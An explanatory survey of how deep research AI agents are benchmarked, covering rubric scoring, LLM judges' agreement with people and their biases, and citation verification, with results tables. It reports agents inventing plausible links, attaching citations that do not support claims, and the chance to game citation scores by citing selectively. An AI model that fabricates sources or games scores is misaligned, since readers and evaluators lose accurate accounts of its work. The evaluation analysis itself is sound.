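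Perplexity's system came first with 70.5% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's search and code tools scored 59.8%, Gemini Deep Research 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research 52.1%. Perplexity's system did best on presentation (90.3%) and much worse on factual accuracy (67.9%) and citations (64.6%).

Perplexity's choices matter because it sells the winning system. Some of them worked against it. The queries came from users who had shown dissatisfaction, often with Perplexity's previous answer. Experts also had to revise the task or its rubric whenever Perplexity's system scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. Other choices may have helped it. The company rewrote the queries to add the kind of detail found in successful runs on its own product, and its staff helped with the final review of the rubrics. It chose its judge based on an internal comparison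 with human graders but gives no agreement figures.

ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II also use rubrics written by people. According to *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the tasks in DeepResearch Bench II come from investigative reports that experts published in open-access venues. This gives the rubric a solid basis, since an expert has already done the research. But a system that reaches a sound conclusion by another route may lose marks for leaving out something the expert happened to include.

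Some criteria cannot be applied consistently. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from ResearchRubrics, DeepResearch Bench II and two other benchmarks, and removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. For example, a criterion that requires the "most up-to-date" information is ambiguous unless it specifies a date or a source.

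### Checklists, error counts and paired comparisons

LiveResearchBench measures each quality with a different method. Wang, Ming and colleagues, from Salesforce and two universities, first interviewed and surveyed people about what they would ask a deep research system. Experts drafted 100 tasks from the responses. The team then had OpenAI's and Google's systems suggest clarifying questions, which experts used to remove ambiguities from the tasks. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each task, and experts corrected it.

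Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, mark every report, and the score is the average of the two.

| Quality | How the judges mark it | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every report | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Yes-or-no questions written for the task | 100% |
| Consistency | A deduction for each contradiction or logical error | 82% |
| Sourcing | A deduction for each factual claim without a proper citation | 85.9% |
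| Depth of analysis | A comparison with another system's report | 92.5% |

The 100% figure for coverage is lenient because it counts every case in which people favoured the marks of either judge or both. Wang, Ming and colleagues also tried an alternative, a single rating from 0 to 10 with a description of each level, which matched people's judgements less than 60% of the time. After an initial favourable assessment, a judge rarely checked the report for mistakes.

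To assess depth, the judges rate both reports from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including causal reasoning and criticism of the evidence. They rate the reports twice, swapping the order the second time, because a judge may favour a report for its position. Du and colleagues had seen signs of this bias when swapping the order of their two reports lowered agreement with experts by almost two points.

Wang, Ming and colleagues tested 17 systems. These are some of their 2025 results, without depth:

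| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Sourcing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Deerflow+, with GPT-5 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| Grok-4 Heavy | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 51.9 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 44.9 | 61.6 |

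The average leaves out most of what a user would want to know. o3 Deep Research covered the tasks thoroughly but left many claims unsourced, while Open Deep Research supplied more sources but missed about a third of the checklist. Only Deerflow+ and Gemini Deep Research scored higher than Open Deep Research on depth. Wang, Ming and colleagues conclude that most systems collect and organise information well but do little analysis.

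Systems that run on GPT-5 took the top three places. GPT-5 had also drafted the checklists and was one of the two judges. Deerflow+, the team's own improved version of an open-source program, added inline citations, so its first place on sourcing is unsurprising.

### Whether the tasks resemble real requests

DRACO has the most direct link to real use, but a language model rewrote the queries heavily. One began as a string of phrases about industrial automation, robots, government initiatives and what they mean for a sales rep. The rewritten task specifies Saudi Arabia and the years 2015 to 2025, names two companies, and lists the sources to prefer. The added detail makes grading more consistent, but the system no longer has to work out what the user wanted.

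DailyReport, from the Chinese company Meituan and a university, starts from trending posts and users' comments on platforms such as Weibo, Facebook and Reddit. Experts turned these into 150 tasks, and language models drafted the rubrics with experts' help. In one task, the system has to list the Chinese universities in the QS top 100 and analyse their strengths and weaknesses. Han and colleagues argue that if the list is wrong, the analysis is worthless, so a grader should not mark the two independently. They split each task into subtasks and score each one as

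$$o=\tfrac12\cdot\text{ins}\cdot(\text{fac}+\text{rat})$$

where *ins* measures whether the report did what the user asked, *fac* whether its facts are right and *rat* whether its reasoning is sound. If the report leaves out the subtask, *ins* is 0 and so is the score. If it does half of what the user asked, with *fac* at 0.8 and *rat* at 1, the score is 0.45.

The task writers also estimated how a user would rate a report that failed at only one subtask. Software uses these estimates to convert the subtask scores into a rating from 1 to 4, where 3 means acceptable. None of the 17 systems reached an average of 3. GPT-5.4 with search tools came closest at 2.89, and five dedicated deep research products scored between 2.17 and 2.48. Some of those products run on older models, such as o3, so the gap does not show that ordinary search tools are better. Every system scored above 0.9 for following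 instructions, but even the best scored only 0.835 for factual accuracy.

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, has newer results and covers both work and everyday life. Crowd workers wrote requests, which experts then developed into 203 tasks in Chinese and English with 4,014 criteria. All 12 models ran in the same harness in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4%, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%, and Tencent's own Hy4 Preview came third with 49.7%.

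The finished tasks differ somewhat from the original requests because a language model removed instructions to create files or interactive pages, and the experts then added requirements to test particular skills, such as resolving conflicts between sources. GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model sometimes asked the user a question. No user was there to answer, so the run could end without a report. A real user who had made a vague request might have preferred the question to a long report on the wrong subject.

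Wang, Jin and colleagues also tightened tasks that proved too easy, much as Perplexity did when its system scored above 90%. A top score of 63% or 70% therefore partly reflects how hard the designers made the test, and does not mean that a typical user would find a third of the report missing or wrong. The scores are more useful for comparing systems on the same tasks.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

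An LLM judge can't be expected to agree with experts much more often than the experts agree with one another. The studies measure agreement in different ways, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test of the judge | What the judge had to decide | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Which of two reports is better | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Whether a report meets a clear criterion | 94.7% | 94.5% |
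| Wang, Jin and colleagues | Whether a report meets a criterion | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| Han and colleagues | Whether a report follows an instruction | 96.5% | 88.4% |

The figures in the first row are low because experts often disagree about which report is better. Choosing at random would match their preference about half the time. Du and colleagues left 13 of the 50 tasks in this comparison out of some calculations because the experts' ratings were too inconsistent. Agreement with the experts is therefore weak evidence that the judge is right.

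People agree much more often about single criteria. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 1,615 criteria, each paired with a deep research report. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the final human labels about as well as people did, measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Peng and colleagues settled the labels by reviewing cases where two groups of annotators disagreed, so the annotators were scored against labels that their own answers had helped determine.

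Wang, Jin and colleagues tested the same model on 402 criteria from LifeSearch, and its accuracy was only 84.3%. Part of the difference may come from using plain accuracy instead of balanced accuracy. Peng and colleagues had also removed ambiguous criteria, whereas the LifeSearch experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 (the table shows this as 83.8% agreement). Accuracy on a new benchmark will probably be closer to 84.3% than to the higher figure.

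In Han and colleagues' comparison, the experts who settled the correct labels could see the judge's answers, which may have swayed them in the judge's favor. The users who rated whole reports could also see the subtask results, so their close agreement with the automatic rating (a weighted kappa of 0.859) is weaker evidence than it appears.

Two judges can have the same balanced accuracy and still produce different scores. Suppose a report meets 24 of 40 criteria. A lenient judge that accepts 99% of the met criteria and wrongly accepts 10% of the others would give it 63% on average. A strict judge that accepts 90% of the met criteria and wrongly accepts 1% of the others would give it 54%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. Peng and colleagues found this kind of difference among the leading models. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning, while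 Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. On average, any two of the three shared only 16% of their errors.

Grading a report repeatedly does not fix such errors. In the LifeSearch test, Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off gave the same answer three times in a row for 99% of the criteria, but its accuracy was under 76%. A judge that follows a rubric perfectly will also repeat any mistake in it, so if an expert wrote down the wrong market size, a report with the right one loses the mark.

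A judge's average scores over many reports agree with people better than its scores for single reports do. On 30 LifeSearch tasks, people and the judge ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, and their rankings of all seven systems had a correlation of 0.89. *DR-Arena*, an automated tournament in which an examiner model keeps making the tasks harder until one system pulls ahead, reports a correlation of 0.94 with a leaderboard based on people's preferences. With six systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives the same figure. High correlations are easy to reach with few systems that differ widely. Du and colleagues report 0.995 for the average scores of four systems, but their plain prompt, which was much worse at comparing individual reports, reached 0.989.

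### Length, polish and related models

Longer reports tend to score higher on LifeSearch, with a correlation of 0.60 between length and score across the 12 models. This may be because longer reports contain more of what the rubrics require. But length alone does not guarantee a high score. Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with reports of about 10,000 characters, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 34.7% with slightly longer ones. Padding existing reports with harmless text and having the judge mark them again could test whether judges favour length itself.

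The scoring rules also affect how much a report gains from being longer. LifeSearch gives no criterion a negative weight, so adding a paragraph carries little risk and might satisfy one more criterion. DRACO deducts points for faults, and in its results o3 Deep Research generated almost three times as much text as Perplexity's leading system and scored 18 points lower. LiveResearchBench deducts points for contradictions, which favors shorter reports because they contain fewer statements that could conflict.

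The failure of the 0-to-10 ratings suggests that polish is a problem mainly when judges give one overall mark. When judges mark qualities separately, good presentation does not seem to raise the other scores much. In LiveResearchBench's published table, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst presentation score and the best consistency score, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 81.9 for presentation but 49.2 for coverage.

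Judges may also favour reports by related models. The best evidence comes from *DRACO*, where three judges marked the same systems:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, with Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity, with Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
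| o3 Deep Research | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

The evidence that judges favour their own company's models is mixed. Compared with the Gemini judge, the Claude judge raised the scores of the two Claude models by 10 and 12 points and those of no other system by more than 5. But Perplexity's systems, which also run on Claude models, gained only 3 to 5 points. GPT-5.2 showed no sign of favouring OpenAI's products, since it lowered their scores by about as much as the others'. Like the Claude judge, it rated Claude Opus 4.5 slightly above o3 Deep Research, so the Gemini judge may have scored the Claude models harshly. In LifeSearch, a Gemini judge ranked the only Gemini model last. A benchmark can reduce the risk of favouritism by using judges from several companies.

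### What happens when the judge changes

*DRACO* describes the ranking as stable across judges. The first four places did stay the same, but fifth place went to either o3 Deep Research or Claude Opus 4.5 depending on the judge, and the gaps between systems changed considerably. Perplexity cites its system's lead over the plain version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model the system runs on, as evidence that the software around the model matters. The system led with every judge, but the lead was 10.7 points with the Gemini judge and 5.4 with the Claude judge.

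DeepResearch Bench had to change its judge in 2026 because Google was going to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, according to a 24 April notice in the project's GitHub repository (Ayanami0730, *DeepResearch Bench*). On 11 May, Ayanami0730 announced that GPT-5.5 had become the official judge. The team had tested three candidates on 200 reports that people had already rated. Each candidate's agreement with the human ratings was 1.3 to 3 points higher than the raters' agreement with one another, and GPT-5.5 did best overall.

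The old and new scores are not interchangeable, even though they agree with people to a similar degree, because one judge can be stricter than another. In DRACO, GPT-5.2 scored every system between 15 and 24 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro did. DeepResearch Bench scores each report relative to a reference report, which should reduce such shifts because a strict judge also marks the reference strictly, but this can't remove them if the judges reward different qualities.

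Some researchers use other judges. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim et al., October 2026) tested four ways of giving an agent access to the web, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both the agents and the judge. The four scored between 0.527 and 0.534 on DeepResearch Bench, which means the judge rated the best reports about 15% higher than the references. Gemini Deep Research scored 48.9, or 0.489, in 2025, but with a different judge, so the difference between its score and these does not measure progress. Measuring progress would require the same judge to grade both the old and new reports.

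## Checking citations against their sources

When a research report states that BYD sold 4.27 million vehicles and links to a web page, the reader can check the figure. The link is useful only if the page exists and contains the figure. Researchers ask four separate questions about citations:

- Does the cited page exist? An agent may invent a plausible address.
- Does the page support the sentence? A real page about BYD may give a different sales figure, or none.
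- Does every claim that needs a source have one? An agent can avoid most citation errors by citing very little.
- Is the source reliable? A page can support a sentence word for word and still be wrong.

Most automatic tests are designed to check support, but dead links and missing citations can also lower their scores.

### An automatic check, step by step

Du and colleagues score the citations in DeepResearch Bench as follows:

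1. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts each statement that has a citation and pairs it with the cited address. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, it keeps only one.
2. Software fetches the text of each page.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the text supports the statement, answering only "support" or "not support".
4. Software calculates citation accuracy and the number of effective citations.

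If the judge accepts *s*ₜ of the *n*ₜ pairs in the report for task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, the two scores are

$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\frac{s_t}{n_t},\qquad \text{effective citations}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$$

Suppose the judge accepts 9 of 10 pairs in one report and 20 of 40 in another. Citation accuracy is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, although the judge accepted only 58% of all the pairs. The number of effective citations is 14.5, the average number of accepted pairs per report. A report with no citations has an accuracy of zero.

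In the 2025 results, Gemini Deep Research averaged 111.2 effective citations with 81.4% accuracy, OpenAI's system 40.8 with 78.0%, and Perplexity's 31.3 with 90.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest accuracy, 94.0%, but only 9.8 effective citations. Neither score is enough alone, because an agent can raise its accuracy by citing only the safest claims and raise its count by citing everything. Redundant citations also inflate the count, since a fact with links to three supporting pages counts three times.

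Du and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its decisions with human decisions on 100 pairs. It matched 96% of the human "support" decisions and 92% of the "not support" ones.

### Links to pages that don't exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. When a link failed, they looked for an archived copy of the page in the Wayback Machine. A copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was none, they classed the address as invented.

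For Gemini Deep Research, 18.5% of the links failed and 13.3% appeared to be invented, compared with 10.1% and 3.5% for OpenAI's system. Rao and colleagues regard their estimates of invented links as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never copied would also count as invented, which pushes the estimates up.

Gemini's share of failed links is almost the same as the 18.6% of its citations that failed Du and colleagues' check. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of links and the second is a share of statement-link pairs. But if the judge rejected citations whose pages didn't load, dead links may explain many of the failures in Du and colleagues' check.

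Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. But a working link may still lead to a source that does not support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical research questions, this happened with 15.9% of the citations to real papers.

### Comparing reports with surveys and Wikipedia articles

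*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 100 published survey papers as models of good research. For each one, a language model wrote a request that the survey would ideally answer, and deep research systems had to write their own survey without citing the original. GPT-4o then found each cited statement, picked out the most relevant passage on the cited page and compared the two. Statements matched their sources 78.9% of the time for OpenAI's system and 72.9% for Google's. In one case, OpenAI's system described a training method correctly but credited it to "Kulkarni", who was not an author of the cited paper.

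Li, Zeng and colleagues also compared the reports' references with those in the surveys. Of the works that OpenAI's system cited, 38.5% appeared in the survey, but its reports included only 3.3% of the survey's references. This recall is low partly because the surveys cite 153 works on average and OpenAI's reports cited about ten. Even if all ten had been in the survey, recall would have been only about 6%.

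In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents to write, without using Wikipedia, about the subjects of 100 recent Wikipedia "Good Articles", which have passed a review by Wikipedia's editors. For each fact in the Wikipedia article, a model looked for a match among the ten most similar statements in the agent's article. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, covered only 30.8% of the facts. For an article on parasitic ants, all the agents gave the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts.

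The same study measured reference accuracy, the share of statements that the cited page supports. The products scored much lower than in the earlier tests:

| Share of citations that passed | Du and colleagues, April–May 2025 | Li, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025 | Wang, Xu and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 78.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 72.9% | 41.7% |
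| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | – | 28.3% |

Perplexity's lower score eight months later probably reflects different tasks and a different way of linking statements to sources more than a decline in the product. In Wiki Live Challenge, if a statement has no link of its own, the extraction model assigns it to the next link in the text. An agent that leaves many sentences uncited therefore gets many failed matches, which Wang, Xu and colleagues give as the likely reason for Perplexity's low score. They treat reference accuracy as a supplementary measure, partly because some pages were behind paywalls.

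Few of the failures were contradictions. For OpenAI's system, the cited page contradicted 4.0% of the statements, which leaves about 39% that it neither supported nor contradicted. These statements may well be true, but the reader can't confirm them from the link.

### Claims without a citation

About 31% of the statements that Li, Zeng and colleagues extracted from OpenAI's reports and 34% of those from Google's had no citation. They had two Gemini models with web access judge each uncited statement three times, and took the majority of the six verdicts. By this measure, 95.8% of OpenAI's uncited statements and 92.2% of Google's were correct.

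These rates are higher than the match rates for cited statements, but that does not mean the uncited statements were more accurate, because a cited statement fails if the page doesn't support it, even if it is true. Two models from one company may also share mistakes. The choice of fact-checker matters too. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own verification agent was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier method, on claims from research reports.

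Checking accuracy also doesn't show whether a statement needed a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a judge decide which statements need one. Concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions do, while transitions and summaries of cited claims do not. A claim that needs a citation and lacks one scores zero for citation recall.

Systems with several agents can lose citations when one agent passes information to another. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), one agent's note cited Berkshire's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the agent that wrote the report paraphrased the note and dropped the citation.

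### Citing the labelled evidence

In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues measure citations by comparing the documents an answer cites with the evidence documents that annotators labelled in advance for the question, without judging any sentences. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are evidence documents, and citation recall is the share of evidence documents that the answer cites.

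In 2025, GPT-5's citations had 83.4% precision and 62.3% recall with the dense retriever, and it cited 4.3 documents per answer. With BM25, precision fell to 71.8% and recall to 51.3%. o3 cited more selectively with the dense retriever, with 91.8% precision and 56.2% recall.

These figures can't be compared with DeepResearch Bench's citation accuracy. An agent gets full credit for citing an evidence document after a sentence that the document doesn't support. It loses precision for citing a page that does support the sentence if the annotators didn't label that page as evidence. Recall also falls if two evidence documents contain the same fact and the agent cites only one. However, the measure needs no LLM judge, and it can show when an answer leaves out relevant evidence.

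### Accurate citations in a misleading report

Suppose a head teacher asks whether a reading programme works, and researchers have run four equally careful trials. The effects are in standard deviations, a common unit for comparing test scores.

| Trial | Pupils | Effect on reading scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +0.30 |
| B | 80 | +0.25 |
| C | 900 | −0.03 |
| D | 1,200 | +0.02 |

The report describes trials A and B correctly and links to both, so its citation accuracy is 100%, but it leaves out the other two trials. The head teacher would conclude from it that the programme raises scores by about 0.27. The average over all four trials, weighted by number of pupils, is 0.02, which is close to no effect.

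If a tester had labelled all four trials as evidence, citation recall would be 50%, which would show that something was missing but not how much the omission mattered. A report that cited only B and D would also have 50% recall, but its average would be 0.03, almost the right answer. To catch the problem, a grader needs a criterion such as "reports that the two largest trials found little or no effect".

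### Whether the source is reliable

Wang, Xu and colleagues counted statements that conflict with Wikipedia and statements that conflict with the cited page, which gives some indirect evidence on reliability. For Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research, 7.6% conflicted with Wikipedia and 4.2% with the cited page. The gap was widest for an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1, at 24.7% and 2.9%. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that this agent may have repeated errors from its sources. But the cited pages supported only 7.3% of its statements, so many of the errors could instead have come from the model's memory.

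A more direct approach is to investigate the source itself. In a procedure from *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a model identifies a document's central numerical claim, searches for evidence for or against it, and checks whether the institution named as the source publishes such work. If the model finds no corroboration, it labels the document misleading. This should catch many invented statistics, but it could also reject a genuine finding that only one source has published.

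### Where the checks break

Some sites block automatic checkers. On a separate set of expert questions, Rao and colleagues found that between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's links returned a "forbidden" response, mostly from academic publishers. When they tried such links in a real browser, 99.7% worked. A paywall may also limit the judge to the abstract when the supporting figure is in the full paper. Pages also change or disappear between the agent's visit and the check, so a failed citation may have been accurate when the agent wrote it.

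Checking one page at a time also fails when a claim combines several sources. An agent can calculate BYD's gross profit per vehicle, about 28,500 yuan, from revenue, margin and sales, so the result may not appear on any page. If those inputs come from different pages, a judge that sees each page alone may reject every citation even though the result is correct. Sometimes the report is at fault. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a claim that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The percentage came from two documents that the agent had read but did not cite.

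*CompareDR* (2026) lets the judge combine evidence from several pages and choose from five verdicts: supported, partly supported, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. The "partly supported" verdict can make a large difference. In OpenBioRQ, the judge found that 37.4% of the citations to real papers fully supported the claim and 46.7% partly supported it. With only two verdicts, the share counted as supported could be anywhere from 37% to 84%, depending on how partial support was treated.

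The judge also needs the full text of each source. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), providing only the beginning makes the share of unsupported citations appear several times higher.

Judges make mistakes even when they have the right text. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and cited pages from one long report, after planting errors in about 60% of the claims. The judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the planted errors, depending on the type. They were much worse at recognising sound citations. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of them and gpt-oss-120B rejected 47%.

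The published scores imply that these two judges wrongly accepted about 14% and 2% of the bad citations, respectively. At the same error rates, a report with 80% sound citations would score about 68% with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and about 43% with gpt-oss-120B. Real reports may contain easier cases than this deliberately difficult test, but a citation score means little unless the tester names the judge and reports its error rates.

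### Unsupported citations in 2026

The broadest measurement from 2026 comes from Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who ran 14 models in the same research agent. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. A claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook, would pass the first two checks and fail the last, because the series is infinite. These are some of the results:

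| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 23% and 61% of the citations failed the last check. The true failure rates may be lower because, as in Wiki Live Challenge, a link can count as the source for earlier sentences that have no link of their own, and the judge rejects uncertain cases. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries that Onweller and colleagues describe. The share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model.

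Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the decline to information overload. The Opus 4.6 figures seem to be based on few citations. With a limit of 50 calls, for example, 98.0% of its links worked and 61.2% of its claims had support, which matches 48 and 30 out of 49. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as GPT-5.4's, but a test with more queries would better estimate how quickly support declines.

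These results are for models running in the researchers' own agent, not for commercial products. The best 2026 evidence on such products is Wiki Live Challenge, where the cited pages supported 67.0% of the statements by Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research, the highest share for any commercial product. Both studies predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the second half of 2026.

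## The live web, archived pages and fixed document collections

Pages that change or disappear affect an agent's searches as well as its citations, so its score can change even when the agent does not. Suppose an agent is given the question about the four car makers in March and gets the ranking wrong because it misses one company's sales figure. In May a journalist publishes a table of gross profit per vehicle, and in June the same agent finds it with its first query and answers correctly. If a company had taken down its annual report instead, the score might have fallen.

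Commercial search engines also keep revising their ranking methods, which are secret, so a tester can't tell whether a change in score comes from the agent, the web or the ranking. Nobody can count the live pages that state a given fact, so testers can't measure what share of the available evidence an agent found.

Testers can make results more repeatable by storing the pages, by also keeping the search service unchanged, or by building a collection in which they know where the evidence is. These methods make the test less realistic, because an agent in ordinary use also has to handle blocked pages, recent news and a vast amount of irrelevant text.

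### Live search over archived pages

FutureSearch, a company that does AI-assisted research for clients, stores the pages but keeps the live search. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, introduced its 89 tasks, which fall into eight categories:

| Category | Tasks | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number | 18 | Total recalls of Class II medical devices in the US | Right or wrong, including the source |
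| Find a dataset | 12 | Share offerings priced at $5 or more, by year since 1980 | Recall |
| Find the original source | 11 | Where a claim about phishing clicks began | Right or wrong |
| Validate a claim | 12 | A ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Closeness to analysts' estimate |
| Derive a number | 10 | Chess.com accounts of titled players closed in 2024 | Right or wrong |
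| Gather evidence | 9 | How hard a certain mathematics benchmark is | Recall |
| List the members of a group | 10 | Working satellites hit in accidental high-speed collisions | F1 or recall |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs, 2019 to 2023 | F1 or recall |

About 40% of the tasks come from work for clients. In another 25%, the agent must reproduce a published analysis while the software blocks the page that contains it. FutureSearch invented the rest.

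To validate a claim, the agent estimates the probability *a* that it is true, and human analysts give their own estimate *h*:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{|a-h|}{\max(h,\,1-h)}$$

If the analysts say 90% and the agent says 60%, the agent scores 0.67. An agent that always says 50% gets at least half marks, whereas one that guesses when asked for a number usually gets nothing. Bosse and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between categories.

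Their search tool, RetroSearch, handles a query as follows:

1. It runs the query through a live Google search.
2. It looks for each result in FutureSearch's archive, with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a fallback.
3. It drops the results that it can't find there.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new extract from the opening of each remaining page.
5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

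Software filled the archive by searching for background on each task, using what it found to generate more specific queries, and storing the results. Bosse and colleagues chose not to have an agent do this because the archive might then have suited agents that search in the same way. The median number of pages per task ranges from about 10,000 for validating claims to 111,000 for gathering evidence.

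RetroSearch serves pages from a stored snapshot instead of the live web, as Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page describes, but Google's live results still determine which pages the agent sees and in what order. If six of Google's ten results are newer than the archive, the agent sees only four. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the live ranking could influence an agent, but assume that the effect is small.

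They tested 11 models on both the live web and the stored pages, running each task twice:

| Model | Live web | Stored pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
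| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Bosse and colleagues conclude that agents perform comparably on the live web and on stored pages, at least in their relative ranking. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.92, but much of that comes from the wide gap between the seven strongest models and the other four. Among the seven, the correlation is about 0.74. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was three points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the live web and seven points behind on stored pages.

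With 89 tasks and two runs, chance could easily explain a difference of 0.05 for one model. But nine of the 11 models did worse on stored pages, which suggests that the archive is missing some useful ones. The archive can also make a task easier by leaving out pages that might mislead an agent, since it is harder to store all of those than to predict which pages lead to the right answer.

This is reasonable evidence that stored pages can separate strong agents from weak ones, but poor evidence that they rank similar agents correctly. Bosse and colleagues collected all the results within two months, so they also didn't test the main purpose of an archive, which is to compare this year's agents with last year's.

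They also couldn't use RetroSearch for commercial deep research products, because outsiders can't replace those products' search tools. They ran the products on the live web instead and left out the 23 tasks that depend on blocking a page. Someone choosing between products usually won't be able to replace their search tools either.

### A fixed search service

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the pages and their ranking fixed, so the same query always returns the same results. Its free service uses a dense retriever to search either of two public collections. ClueWeb22-B has about 87 million popular English pages from 2022, and the FineWeb snapshot has more than 180 million documents from a crawl in late 2024.

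The service also supplies the stored text of any page in the collection. A citation checker can therefore read exactly what the agent read.

To find out how the fixed service affects scores, Ning and colleagues used 1,000 real Bing queries whose users had clicked on many pages. A language model extracted key points from the clicked pages, and a judge checked what share of them each report covered. Five systems ran once with their usual commercial search and once with ClueWeb22-B:

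| System | Key points covered, commercial search | Key points covered, fixed service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Only two systems, which had almost equal scores, swapped places in the ranking. Four of the five covered more of the reference points with the fixed service, but the collection was bound to suit these questions because their reference points came from clicked pages in ClueWeb22. The higher coverage therefore doesn't show that the service searches better than a commercial engine. Citation precision fell by about four points for each of the two systems that cite sources properly.

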